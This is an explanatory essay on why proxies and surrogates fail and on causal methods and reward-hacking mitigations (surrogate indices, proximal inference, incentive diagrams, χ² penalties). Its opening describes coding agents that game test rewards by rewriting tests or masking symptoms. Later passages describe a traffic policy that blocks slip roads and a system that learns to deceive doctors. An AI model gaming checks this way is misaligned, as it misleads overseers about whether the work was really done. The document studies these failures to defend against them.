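Developers can run code instead of relying on an evaluator's impression of it, and they often use tests as the reward when training coding systems. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that tests are a narrow signal, because the reward depends on a result that a computer can check and not on how the system reached it. They note that people nevertheless tend to assume that using tests prevents reward hacking.

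When a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs, repairs a fault, passing tests are the proxy and the defect is the hidden cause. Suppose an online shop's program crashes while printing labels for some customers. The crash occurs because another program, which imports customer records, sometimes loses the address:

import defect → missing address → crash → failed test

import defect → missing address → lost parcel

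The agent could correct the import program, which would stop both the crashes and the lost parcels. It could make the label program print a blank line when there is no address, so that the test passes but the parcel still goes astray. It could also rewrite the test so that it always passes, which would fix neither problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues list rewriting tests among the ways that agents exploit their environment.

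If the reward is the test result, these three repairs score the same. Printing a blank line may be the easiest, because the agent can do it in the file where the crash occurs without finding out why the address is missing.

The share of accepted repairs that leave the defect in place depends on how hard the defect is to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt at an easy defect has a 30% chance of correcting it and a 5% chance of only making the tests pass. If the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, and the chances stay the same, about 14% of accepted repairs will leave the defect in place. For a harder defect with a 2% chance of a true correction and the same 5% chance of a false one, the figure is about 71%. More attempts make a passing repair more likely but don't change these shares. A high pass rate on hard problems therefore needs more checking than the same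 rate on easy ones.

A further test that checks for an address on every label would catch the blank line, but not a repair that printed the shop's own address whenever the customer's was missing. As with the exam and the homework, a second measure helps only if no shortcut satisfies both. A programmer who reads the repair may notice the blank line, but if someone else is responsible for the import program, the programmer may not know why addresses go missing either.

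Stopping the crash can still be worthwhile while somebody looks for the cause, since other customers need their labels. But the crash also alerted the shop to the missing addresses. If the shop closes the fault report when the tests pass, it may not hear about them again until customers complain about undelivered parcels.

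## What data would separate symptom from cause

The simplest way to tell symptom actions from cause actions is to measure the target itself in a random sample of cases. The online shop with the missing addresses could check its repairs by ringing a few randomly chosen customers each week and asking whether their parcels had arrived. If the target takes too long to appear, measuring the hidden cause directly may be enough, as with a blood test for infection on the ward.

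### Measuring a sample and randomising actions

A sample shows how patients are doing but not which treatment is responsible. To find that out, the ward can choose each patient's treatment at random and measure the target in a random tenth of each group. The difference between the groups estimates the treatment's effect on the target, whatever hidden causes exist, because only chance decided who received which treatment. The ward must still assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome and that future patients will resemble these.

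The proxy remains useful in such a trial. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, study cases where researchers seldom observe the target but have many surrogate measurements. They work out how much precision the surrogates add, without assuming that a surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. They say that assumption is common but "almost always fail[s] in practice".

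In the constructed example with two treatments, the prediction from the old records was that harm would fall by 1, but it really falls by 0.25. The ward can detect and correct this error of 0.75 by measuring harm in random samples of treated and untreated patients. The reading accounts for 80% of the variation in harm between patients (the square of the 0.89 correlation), so if the ward has readings for everybody, it needs to measure harm in only about a fifth as many patients as it would without them. A strong correlation doesn't show that lowering the reading helps, but it reduces the number of patients needed to find out.

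A larger log of readings would not have corrected the prediction, just as more records could not separate the two models of the sign and the complication. With 100 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the predicted fall in harm would run from about 0.75 to 1.25, and with 10,000, from about 0.975 to 1.025. Both intervals miss the true value of 0.25, so the larger log only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Evaluating for the long term* describes an industry workshop whose participants had seen intervals for a predicted long-run outcome that were often much narrower than those for the measured outcome. These intervals leave out any error from confounding.

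Randomised trials can also be too small to detect rare harms or too short to detect late ones. Their results cover only the actions tested, so if an optimiser finds a new way to change the symptom, that action needs its own trial.

### Instruments

Sometimes nobody can set the proxy at random, but something else changes it in a way that is as good as random. An *instrument* is a variable that changes the proxy, shares no hidden cause with the proxy or the target, and affects the target only through the proxy. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, point out that this method, unlike most work with surrogates, allows a hidden confounder between the middle variable and the outcome. If the relationships are linear:

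effect of proxy on target = (instrument's effect on target) / (instrument's effect on proxy)

In an earlier example of the surrogate paradox, a treatment lowered a protective fever by 0.5 and raised harm by 0.1. If the treatment affects harm only through the fever, each unit of fever changes harm by 0.1 / −0.5 = −0.2. Using the treatment as an instrument thus recovers the fever's true, protective effect, even though each unit of fever goes with 0.4 more harm in untreated patients.

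But the example of a drug with a direct side effect produces the same numbers for every patient, treated or not. In that example, each unit of the surrogate actually adds 0.4 to harm, and the drug causes harm through its side effect. No trial of this one drug could distinguish the two cases, however many patients it enrolled. The trial does show that the drug is harmful, which is all a doctor needs to know before prescribing it. Any conclusion about whether the fever itself helps or harms depends on the assumption that the drug affects the outcome only through the fever.

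A second treatment that works differently can make that assumption easier to judge. If cooling blankets lowered the fever by 1 and had no side effects, harm would rise by 0.2 in the first case and fall by 0.4 in the second. Instruments also fail when they are weak. If one moves the proxy by only 0.01, the formula multiplies any error in the measured effect on the target by 100.

### Two symptoms of one hidden cause

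Doctors, like the expert program that could see the whole Pong screen, often act on information that is missing from the records. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives early warning signs and clinical intuition as examples. The usual remedy is to compare patients who match on the recorded facts. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui, 2020) argues that this is not enough, because those facts are at best proxies for the real confounders. *Proximal causal inference* instead gives two of the proxies separate roles.

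Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, prove when this works. Suppose the hidden confounder is whether an illness is severe, and the proxies are a patient's pulse and a laboratory test. The method needs three conditions:

- Among patients with the same severity and treatment, pulse is unrelated to death.
- Among patients with the same severity, the test result is unrelated to pulse and treatment.
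- Pulse and test result are correlated among treated patients and also among untreated ones.

The records can confirm only the last condition, because the others involve severity. In this invented example, the four groups are equally large, and the hospital can't see the column for severity:

| Group | Severe illness | Positive test | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, fast pulse | 90% | 74% | 37% |
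| Treated, normal pulse | 60% | 56% | 28% |
| Untreated, fast pulse | 40% | 44% | 36% |
| Untreated, normal pulse | 10% | 26% | 24% |

Overall, 32.5% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients died, so the treatment looks slightly harmful. But doctors mostly treated the severe cases.

Among treated patients, the share with a positive test and the share who died both rise in a straight line with the share who are severely ill. The hospital can therefore relate deaths to test results without knowing anybody's severity. Let w₁ and d₁ be the shares with a positive test and who died in the fast-pulse group, w₀ and d₀ the same shares in the normal-pulse group, and w the share of all patients with a positive test, which is 50%. The death rate if everybody received the treatment is:

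d₀ + (w − w₀) × (d₁ − d₀) / (w₁ − w₀) = 28 + (50 − 56) × 9/18 = 25%

The same calculation for untreated patients gives 24 + (50 − 26) × 12/18 = 40%. The treatment therefore prevents 15 deaths per 100 patients, the true effect in this example. Ordinary matching on both pulse and test result would give death rates of 30.6% with treatment and 32.6% without, a benefit of two deaths per 100.

If the measurements are continuous and the relationships are linear, two regressions replace the table. One predicts the outcome from the treatment and pulse, with coefficients a and b. The other predicts the test result from the same two variables, with coefficients c and d. The treatment's effect is a − b × c/d.

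The formulas divide by the strength of the link between the two proxies, so a weak link makes the answer unreliable. Each proxy also needs at least as many categories as the hidden cause, so two yes-or-no proxies are not enough if severity has three levels. In some such cases, or with only one proxy, Miao and colleagues can still test whether the treatment has any effect, but they can't calculate its size.

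*The Proximal ID Algorithm* (2021) suggests using medical tests ordered before and after the treatment. A later test can help separate symptom from cause only if it responds to the disease and not to the drug, which rules out temperature taken an hour after a dose of paracetamol. A symptom that an optimiser has learned to control is unsuitable for the same reason.

Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, points out that methods like the one above need somebody to assign each proxy its role and are hard to use with many proxies. Methods that try to reconstruct the hidden variable stay biased if the reconstruction is wrong. Jung proposes learning a short summary of all the measurements that makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. In reinforcement learning, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proximal inference to correct the rewards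 in an expert's records. Their model of what happens next still averages over the expert's behaviour, so it may be wrong for a system that behaves differently.

### The surrogate index

None of these methods helps much if the target will not appear for ten years. Athey and colleagues combine two sets of data to avoid the wait. A short experiment records the treatment and several early outcomes. Older records, often of different people, contain the same early outcomes and the long-term outcome but not the treatment. The researchers use the older records to predict the long-term outcome from the early ones, and they call this prediction the *surrogate index*. They then measure how the treatment changes the index. In the linear case:

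long-term effect = Σ (effect on each early outcome) × (that outcome's weight in the older records)

This gives the right answer under three assumptions. The experiment must be free of confounding, which randomisation ensures. The early outcomes must account for the treatment's whole effect, as in Prentice's fourth criterion. And people with the same background and early outcomes must have the same long-term prospects in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*.

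Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, in the 1980s. A trial had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed both groups for nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

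Over the nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The increase in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have expected nearly twice the true benefit. The surrogate index for those six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points for the nine-year effect. With only one quarter of data, the estimate was 1.1 points, because that period was too short to capture most of the effect.

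The researchers could also test their assumptions because they had the real outcomes. At six quarters they found no sign that the programme affected employment in a way the early outcomes missed, but the comparability test failed. The estimate was still close, perhaps because a gap between two places cancels out when researchers compare treated and untreated people, provided the gap is the same for everybody. Nobody can run these tests in ordinary use, where no dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme.

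A surrogate index can fail badly when the new action differs from the actions that produced the old records. In one of the paper's examples, the records come from informative advertisements, where people who click often go on to buy. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making people more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks predicts sales that never happen. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error. The ward's mistaken prediction also came from a surrogate index, with the reading as its only early outcome.

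Hidden confounding causes errors even when the early outcomes account for the whole effect. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a website more both this week and next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that an index ignoring such confounding overestimates long-term effects, and that engagement could rise while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) uses proxies of the hidden confounder to deal with this.

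A permanent change raises a further problem because it keeps acting after the experiment ends. According to *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023), the index captures only the part of the effect that passes through the early outcomes.

### Pools of past experiments

Online platforms can use past experiments instead of the older records, since the largest platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. This is the same idea as trial-level surrogacy in medicine. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses experiments that each measured effects on both short-term metrics and the long-term outcome to choose the combination of metrics expected to best track that outcome in the next experiment. The method requires the next experiment to resemble the earlier ones.

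Randomisation protects each experiment from confounding, but comparing short-term and long-term effects across experiments can reintroduce it. Suppose a platform divides its users at random and changes nothing. If one group happens to contain more people with free time, that group will show higher engagement both this week and in six months. Across hundreds of these placebo experiments, the estimated short-term and long-term effects will be strongly correlated, although neither effect exists. Larger experiments reduce this bias. So does estimating the short-term effect from one half of each experiment's users and the long-term effect from the other, because chance differences in the two halves are independent. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) develops methods for experiments with small effects, where the bias is worst.

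Results from the platforms are fairly encouraging. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that an index based on two weeks of Netflix data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data about 95% of the time. But two months is still short, and agreeing on a decision is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. *Evaluating for the long term* describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality signals, including one for clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. In both cases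 a platform that looked only at the early figure would have chosen the wrong policy.

Pools of experiments also have gaps. Teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long ones mostly show moderate effects. An index needs at least as many long experiments as it has components, and many organisations have too few. Most workshop participants thought an index works well only for experiments like those it was learned from, so an index learned from changes to notifications could mislead a team that changes the ranking. They still preferred experiments to observational records. For a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several observational methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

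### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If no assumptions are believable enough to justify a single answer, the data may still rule some answers out. In the two-model example, removing the sign from everybody would leave a complication rate between 10% and 60%. The worst-case method that Li and colleagues used for Pong relies on the lower end of such a range.

Athey and colleagues calculated that, without the assumption that early outcomes account for the whole effect, the job-training programme's effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. These ranges are finite only because employment must lie between 0% and 100%, so for an outcome with no limits, the data would not rule out an effect of any size.

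*Sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the programme also had a direct effect on employment, of up to c points in either direction, that the early outcomes missed. If comparability holds, the true effect is within c points of the estimate, leaving aside sampling error. If the estimate is 6.1 and c is 2, the true effect lies between 4.1 and 8.1. The missed effect would have to lower employment by 6.1 points to cancel the benefit, and somebody who knows the programme can judge whether that is plausible.

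| Data | What to observe | What to assume | What it gives | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised actions | Action, and the target in a random sample | Future cases resemble the trial | Effect of the action on the target | Too small or too short; new actions appear |
| Instrument | Instrument, proxy and target | Instrument affects the target only through the proxy | Effect of the proxy on the target | Another route to the target; weak instrument |
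| Two proxies of a hidden cause | Action, target and both proxies | Each proxy keeps to its role | Effect of the action on the target | Action changes a proxy; weak link between proxies |
| Surrogate index | Early outcomes in a trial; early and late outcomes in older records | Early outcomes carry the whole effect; the two groups are comparable | Long-term effect of the action | Side effects; hidden confounding; new kinds of action |
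| Past experiments | Effects on proxy and target in each | New experiment resembles the old ones | Prediction of the long-term effect | Shared noise; too few long experiments |
| Bounds | Whatever is available | A limit on the target or on hidden effects | A range of possible effects | Range too wide to guide a decision |

### Health costs and health needs

Sometimes the best remedy is to stop using the old proxy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial algorithm of a kind that affects millions of patients. Health systems use such algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. This one predicted how much each patient's care would cost:

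illness → cost ← access to care

Sicker patients cost more, but so do patients with easier access to care. Black patients had less access, so at any given score for predicted cost they were considerably sicker than White patients. More cost data could not have fixed this. Suppose one patient has four serious conditions but rarely sees a doctor and costs $6,000 a year, while another has two conditions and costs $7,000. A perfect prediction of cost would still rank the healthier patient first.

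Changing the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost would reverse that order. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate shows how much the choice of proxy matters, but it doesn't measure how much healthier those patients would become.

Illness is a better proxy than cost, but records of illness also depend on access to care, because a doctor has to make the diagnosis. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also point out the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Some very sick patients might gain little from it. If there are fewer places than eligible patients, a health system could allocate some places by lottery and measure the benefit directly.

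### An anchor for the value of content

We can't directly observe whether a person values a post. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a hidden yes-or-no cause of what users do, such as clicking, replying or sharing. To connect this hidden variable to the data, the paper uses an *anchor*, a behaviour whose meaning is assumed. On Twitter, the anchor was clicking "See less often" on a notification, which the paper assumes nobody does to a notification they value.

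A simplified version with invented numbers shows why one anchor can be enough. Suppose users click "See less often" on 1% of all notifications, and only on ones they don't value. If designers assume that users value half of all notifications, the click rate on the other half is 2%. If the click rate on notifications that users reply to is 0.2%, then 0.2/2 = 10% of those are unvalued, and a reply indicates value with 90% probability.

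The calculation assumes that users are equally likely to reject an unvalued notification whatever else they do with it. Milli and colleagues found that this assumption was wrong for opening and clicking, because people often look at a notification before they reject it. Without a correction for this, the model estimated a 32% chance that a clicked notification was valued, less than the 50% assumed for notifications in general. With the correction, the estimate rose to 65%, and the estimate for a notification that received a reply was 93%.

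The researchers fitted the model to three days of notifications on Twitter, but several of its inputs were assumptions. They assumed that users valued 50% of notifications overall and none of those that Twitter had sent at random. They evaluated the model by checking whether its results made sense, for example whether stronger signs of interest indicated more value. They did not report whether users were better off when Twitter chose notifications this way.

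An anchor also shows only what a behaviour indicates when users act freely. If Twitter prompted people to reply, replies would become weaker evidence of value. If it made the "See less often" button harder to find, estimated value could rise even if users didn't like the notifications any better. The company would need to refit the model after each change of this kind, and hiding the button would also make the anchor itself less reliable.

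### The price of better data

Delay is often the biggest drawback of long experiments. The job-training researchers waited nine years for their final outcome, while a typical experiment on an online platform lasts between three days and three months. Long experiments also require engineers to maintain two versions of a product, and they keep some users from a version that may be better. Participants in the industry workshop still thought even a few long experiments were worth running, because without them nobody can check whether a surrogate works.

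Measuring hidden causes can also intrude on people's privacy. A blood test, a survey about wellbeing or a nine-year record of somebody's earnings is more sensitive than a temperature reading or a click. Sampling limits the intrusion, since the ward in the first example needed to test only some of its patients. The surrogate index also helps because researchers don't have to link one person's records across the two datasets, though somebody must still have followed the people in the older records for years.

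Experiments raise a different ethical problem when one group is likely to do worse. Facebook's experiment gave some users a lower-quality feed for two years, but without it the company might not have learned that quality signals increase activity in the long run. The possible harm is greater in medicine, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. Randomisation is easiest to justify when experts don't know which option is better and the investigators will stop if one group does badly, as they did in the arrhythmia trial.

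A better measure can also become unreliable once a system optimises it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where engagement after 7 days had predicted engagement after 60 days. A team could raise the early figure by sending every user a notification on the seventh day, but the figure would then no longer predict later engagement. Similarly, if the ward adds its blood test to the system's score, the system can raise that score by finding a drug that changes the test result without clearing the infection. The ward can reduce this risk by keeping some measurements out of the score and by running a new randomised comparison when the system adopts a new treatment, but both add to the cost of collecting data.

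## What a causal model adds, and what to do when the cause stays hidden

On the ward, the system can use a causal model to predict what each treatment will do, and the designers can use it to define the score in terms of the infection instead of the fever. If the score is still based on the fever, an accurate model only makes the system better at treating the symptom.

The linear-cost version of the constructed example shows this. A unit of disease treatment costs 4, a unit of symptom treatment costs 1, and the budget is 4. Suppose the score counts only the reading, and the system's model wrongly assumes that the symptom treatment has no effect. The system spends the whole budget on the disease treatment, and harm falls by 1. With an accurate model, it spends the budget on the symptom treatment instead, because that lowers the reading by the same amount for a quarter of the cost, and harm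 doesn't fall at all.

If the score counts harm, a better causal model helps. A system that relies on the old records predicts that harm will fall by 0.8 whenever the reading falls by 1, whichever treatment lowered it. It predicts a benefit of 3.2 from spending the budget on the symptom and 0.8 from spending it on the disease, so it treats the symptom and patients gain nothing. With an accurate causal model, it treats the disease instead, and harm falls by 1.

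### Drawing an agent's incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use *causal influence diagrams* to work out what a system gains by controlling. These are causal graphs with two special kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and the arrows into it come from whatever the agent observes beforehand. A utility node stands for what the agent tries to maximise. If the ward's score counts the reading, the diagram contains these paths:

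treatment → infection → temperature → reading → score

treatment → temperature → reading → score

treatment → reading → score

infection → survival

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling it is a means to a higher score. The incentive exists if changing the decision would still change the expected score when the decision can affect the score only through that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score.

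The ward's system may therefore have an incentive to control the infection, the temperature and the reading. It has no incentive to control survival, because no path leads from survival to the score. To check whether the system can raise its score without treating the infection, we can delete the infection from the diagram and see whether any path still connects treatment to score. Two paths remain, one through paracetamol and one through cooling the thermometer. If the score were based on survival instead, and treatment affected survival only through the infection, no path would remain.

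Designers can sometimes remove a causal path between a system's actions and its reward. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, but they also change users' opinions, and a more emotional user may click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer raises the reward. The model must predict what the original user would click, for example by learning from posts that users saw one at a time. Otherwise its predictions will reflect the influence of earlier posts.

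A system redesigned to remove the incentive might still polarise its users by accident, because the definition of an incentive ignores side effects. A path in the diagram also shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. And somebody has to know the graph. Designers usually know what their score depends on, but the ward's designers might not know, for instance, how fever affects survival.

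### Pointing at the right variable

To score the cause instead of the symptom, designers have to tell the system which variable they mean. A blood test can identify an infection fairly well, but health, learning and happiness are harder to specify. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that what people value is often a latent variable in their own model of the world, one they infer rather than observe. A system with a different model may predict everything people see without having any variable that clearly corresponds to what they value.

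Suppose the designers try to make health the system's goal by training it on 1,000 patients whom a doctor has labelled well or ill, 50 of them wrongly. In the system's model, a variable for the patient's actual condition matches 950 labels, while a variable for the doctor's belief matches all 1,000. Training therefore favours the doctor's belief, and a system that maximises it will learn to convince doctors that their patients are well. Correcting the 50 labels would reverse the result, but someone would have to know which patients the doctor had misjudged.

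The variable that people care about may not exist. A physician in 1700 might have asked for a treatment that restored the balance of the humours, the four fluids that many physicians still thought governed health. An accurate model of the body has no such variable. The physician presumably also wanted the patient to live and be free of pain, so a system could aim for that instead. But choosing this goal requires a judgement about what the physician valued, which more medical data can't settle.

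### Whether a system can learn the causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The changes are *local interventions*, which fix a variable, shift it by a set amount or transform it in some other way that doesn't depend on the other variables. The agent must also handle random mixtures of these interventions. It is told which change has happened but can't retrain.

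If the agent always chooses the best decision, its decisions alone are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences its utility. If its decisions fall short of the best by up to δ, they are enough to work out an approximation. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the approximation may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after any such change.

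The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. In a simplified case, an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a patient has an infection. We tell it that somebody has already cured the patient with probability p. If a share q of patients normally have the infection, the chance that this patient has it is now (1 − p) × q, and the best guess switches from "infected" to "not infected" when that chance falls below one half. An agent that switches at p = 0.375 must be acting as if q were 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating the test after vaccinating everybody would show what the agent has learned about the effect of vaccination.

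The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must handle changes to every variable in its environment, including those it can't observe. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the result can fail in a few finely balanced cases. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, as when a doctor assesses patients' risk without treating them. This excludes the ward's system, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the theorem to systems like it. They also expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model.

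Even an extended theorem would not guarantee the safety of the ward's patients, because it covers only the variables that influence the agent's utility. A system that could control the reading under almost any conditions would need to model infection and fever, since both affect the reading, but would not need to model survival.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a robust agent. If the training data fit two causal models equally well, as the hospital's records did for the sign and the complication, the agent can't learn which is right.

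Hidden variables make this problem worse. Suppose two independent hidden variables, A and B, each follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and two instruments record A + B and A − B. The two readings are then independent. In a rival model, one instrument records √2A and the other records √2B. Both models predict the same distribution of readings, so more readings can't distinguish them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that a similar problem affects a much wider class of models unless researchers make further assumptions.

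Interventions can help distinguish the two models. If a drug lowers A by one unit and leaves B alone, both readings fall by one unit. In the rival model, a drug that acts on one hidden variable changes only one reading. So if both readings fall, and we know the drug acts on only one hidden variable, we can reject the rival model. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied hidden variables that also influence one another. When all the relationships are linear, one suitable intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover them. If even one variable has no intervention, different models can fit the same data.

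These conditions are hard to meet in a hospital, where a drug may act on the infection and the kidneys at once. The recovered variables are also unlabelled, so somebody still has to recognise which one is the infection. Recovering them therefore does not solve the pointers problem.

### Good decisions from inaccurate estimates

Some decisions may not need an accurate causal model. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) describe a firm that will send customers an offer if it raises their chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point. Suppose the true effect on one customer is 2 points, and one model estimates 9 points while another estimates 0.5. The second estimate is much closer to the truth, but only the first leads the firm to make the right decision and send the offer.

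They recommend training models to minimise *regret* instead of the error in the estimated effect. Regret is the average difference between the outcome of the best action and that of the chosen action. They also argue that confounded data can support decisions as well as experimental data, or better, because firms often have far more confounded data. A non-causal model that predicts some other quantity may also support good decisions.

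This is right as long as the errors don't change the decision. If the true effect is τ and confounding adds a bias b, the decision stays the same when τ and τ + b are on the same side of the threshold. For the cautious hospital visitors, confounding exaggerated the benefit of vaccination but did not make it bad advice. On the ward, however, each unit of symptom treatment appears in the old records to lower harm by 0.8, so treatment looks worth buying at any price below 0.8 per unit, although its true benefit is zero.

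The argument is strongest when people have already chosen a plausible action and only need to decide who should receive it. A firm can then run a trial of the whole policy, which Fernández-Loría and Provost report many firms routinely do. The argument is weaker for an optimiser that compares thousands of actions, because the action that looks best is often one whose benefit the model overestimates. The firm also needs to choose the right outcome to optimise, because targeting the right customers for raising sales may not maximise profit.

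### Restricting the actions

When nobody can observe the cause or model it reliably, designers can still limit what the system does. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim argues that causal Goodhart becomes possible as soon as a system is allowed to use any method to pursue its goal in a complex environment. He thought deployed systems had mostly avoided the problem because people used their own causal understanding to choose which actions the systems could take.

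The ward could likewise allow only treatments known to work through the infection. In the constructed example, this saves the money the system would have wasted on the symptom. With linear costs and a shared budget, all of that money goes to treating the disease.

The drawback of this rule is that the system can't use a helpful treatment until somebody has established how it works. The rule also depends on what "known" means. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, many doctors thought they knew how suppressing premature beats would save lives.

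A commenter on Manheim's post suggests asking the system to explain how its plan will change the proxy. If the proxy for happiness is an online questionnaire and the plan is to hack the questionnaire, people can reject the plan without understanding how the hack works. Manheim replies that people often don't understand the domain well enough for this. He also doubts that penalising a system for its impact would help, because the system would predict that impact with the same mistaken causal model.

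### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, limit how far a system may move from a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving that people consider acceptable. They define a good proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy.

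In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally. But a system that maximised average speed used its cars to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage never arrived.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

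Both gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. The χ² term measures how much the new policy changes the share of time spent in each combination of situation and action:

χ² = Σ (new share)² / (old share) − 1

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.375. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.375, so the new policy might be worse than the old one. The researchers therefore train the system to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The bound doesn't apply to a policy that does anything the reference policy never does.

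This penalty depends on how unusual an action is, whether or not it works through the cause. Suppose staff now cool the thermometers of 1% of patients and a new policy would do it for 50%. Then √χ² is 4.9. If staff already give paracetamol to half the patients and a new policy would give it to 90%, √χ² is only 0.8. The method therefore protects well against unusual symptom actions but poorly against common ones. Common symptom actions should also lower r, which calls for a larger penalty, but designers have to know r to make that adjustment.

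Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In the tomato garden, the robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant appear watered. In the language model test, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
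|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin for diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

With the penalty for straying from the reference policy, the system achieved about 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave for traffic, and 86% for insulin. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%. The proxy there left out the political damage restrictions cause, and staying close to the reference policy can't supply that missing information. In the tomato garden, the penalised system did better than the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward can't have found the best policy.

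The penalty's effect depends on what it compares. Developers of language models usually penalise differences from the reference policy in the actions chosen at each step. In the insulin simulation, this penalty produced no improvement over the reference policy. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step still let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers who can't measure the true reward can't choose the penalty strength that way.

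### Preparing for the worst proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of these. Their lower bound, in the same units as before, is:

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

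With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, this guarantees a gain of 0.46, compared with 0.375 under the earlier bound.

They compared this method with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty in the same five environments. In this table, the reference policy scores zero, and "worst case" means the average reward under the least favourable true reward.

| Environment | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: worst-case training | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: worst-case training |
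|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin for diabetes | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato garden | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

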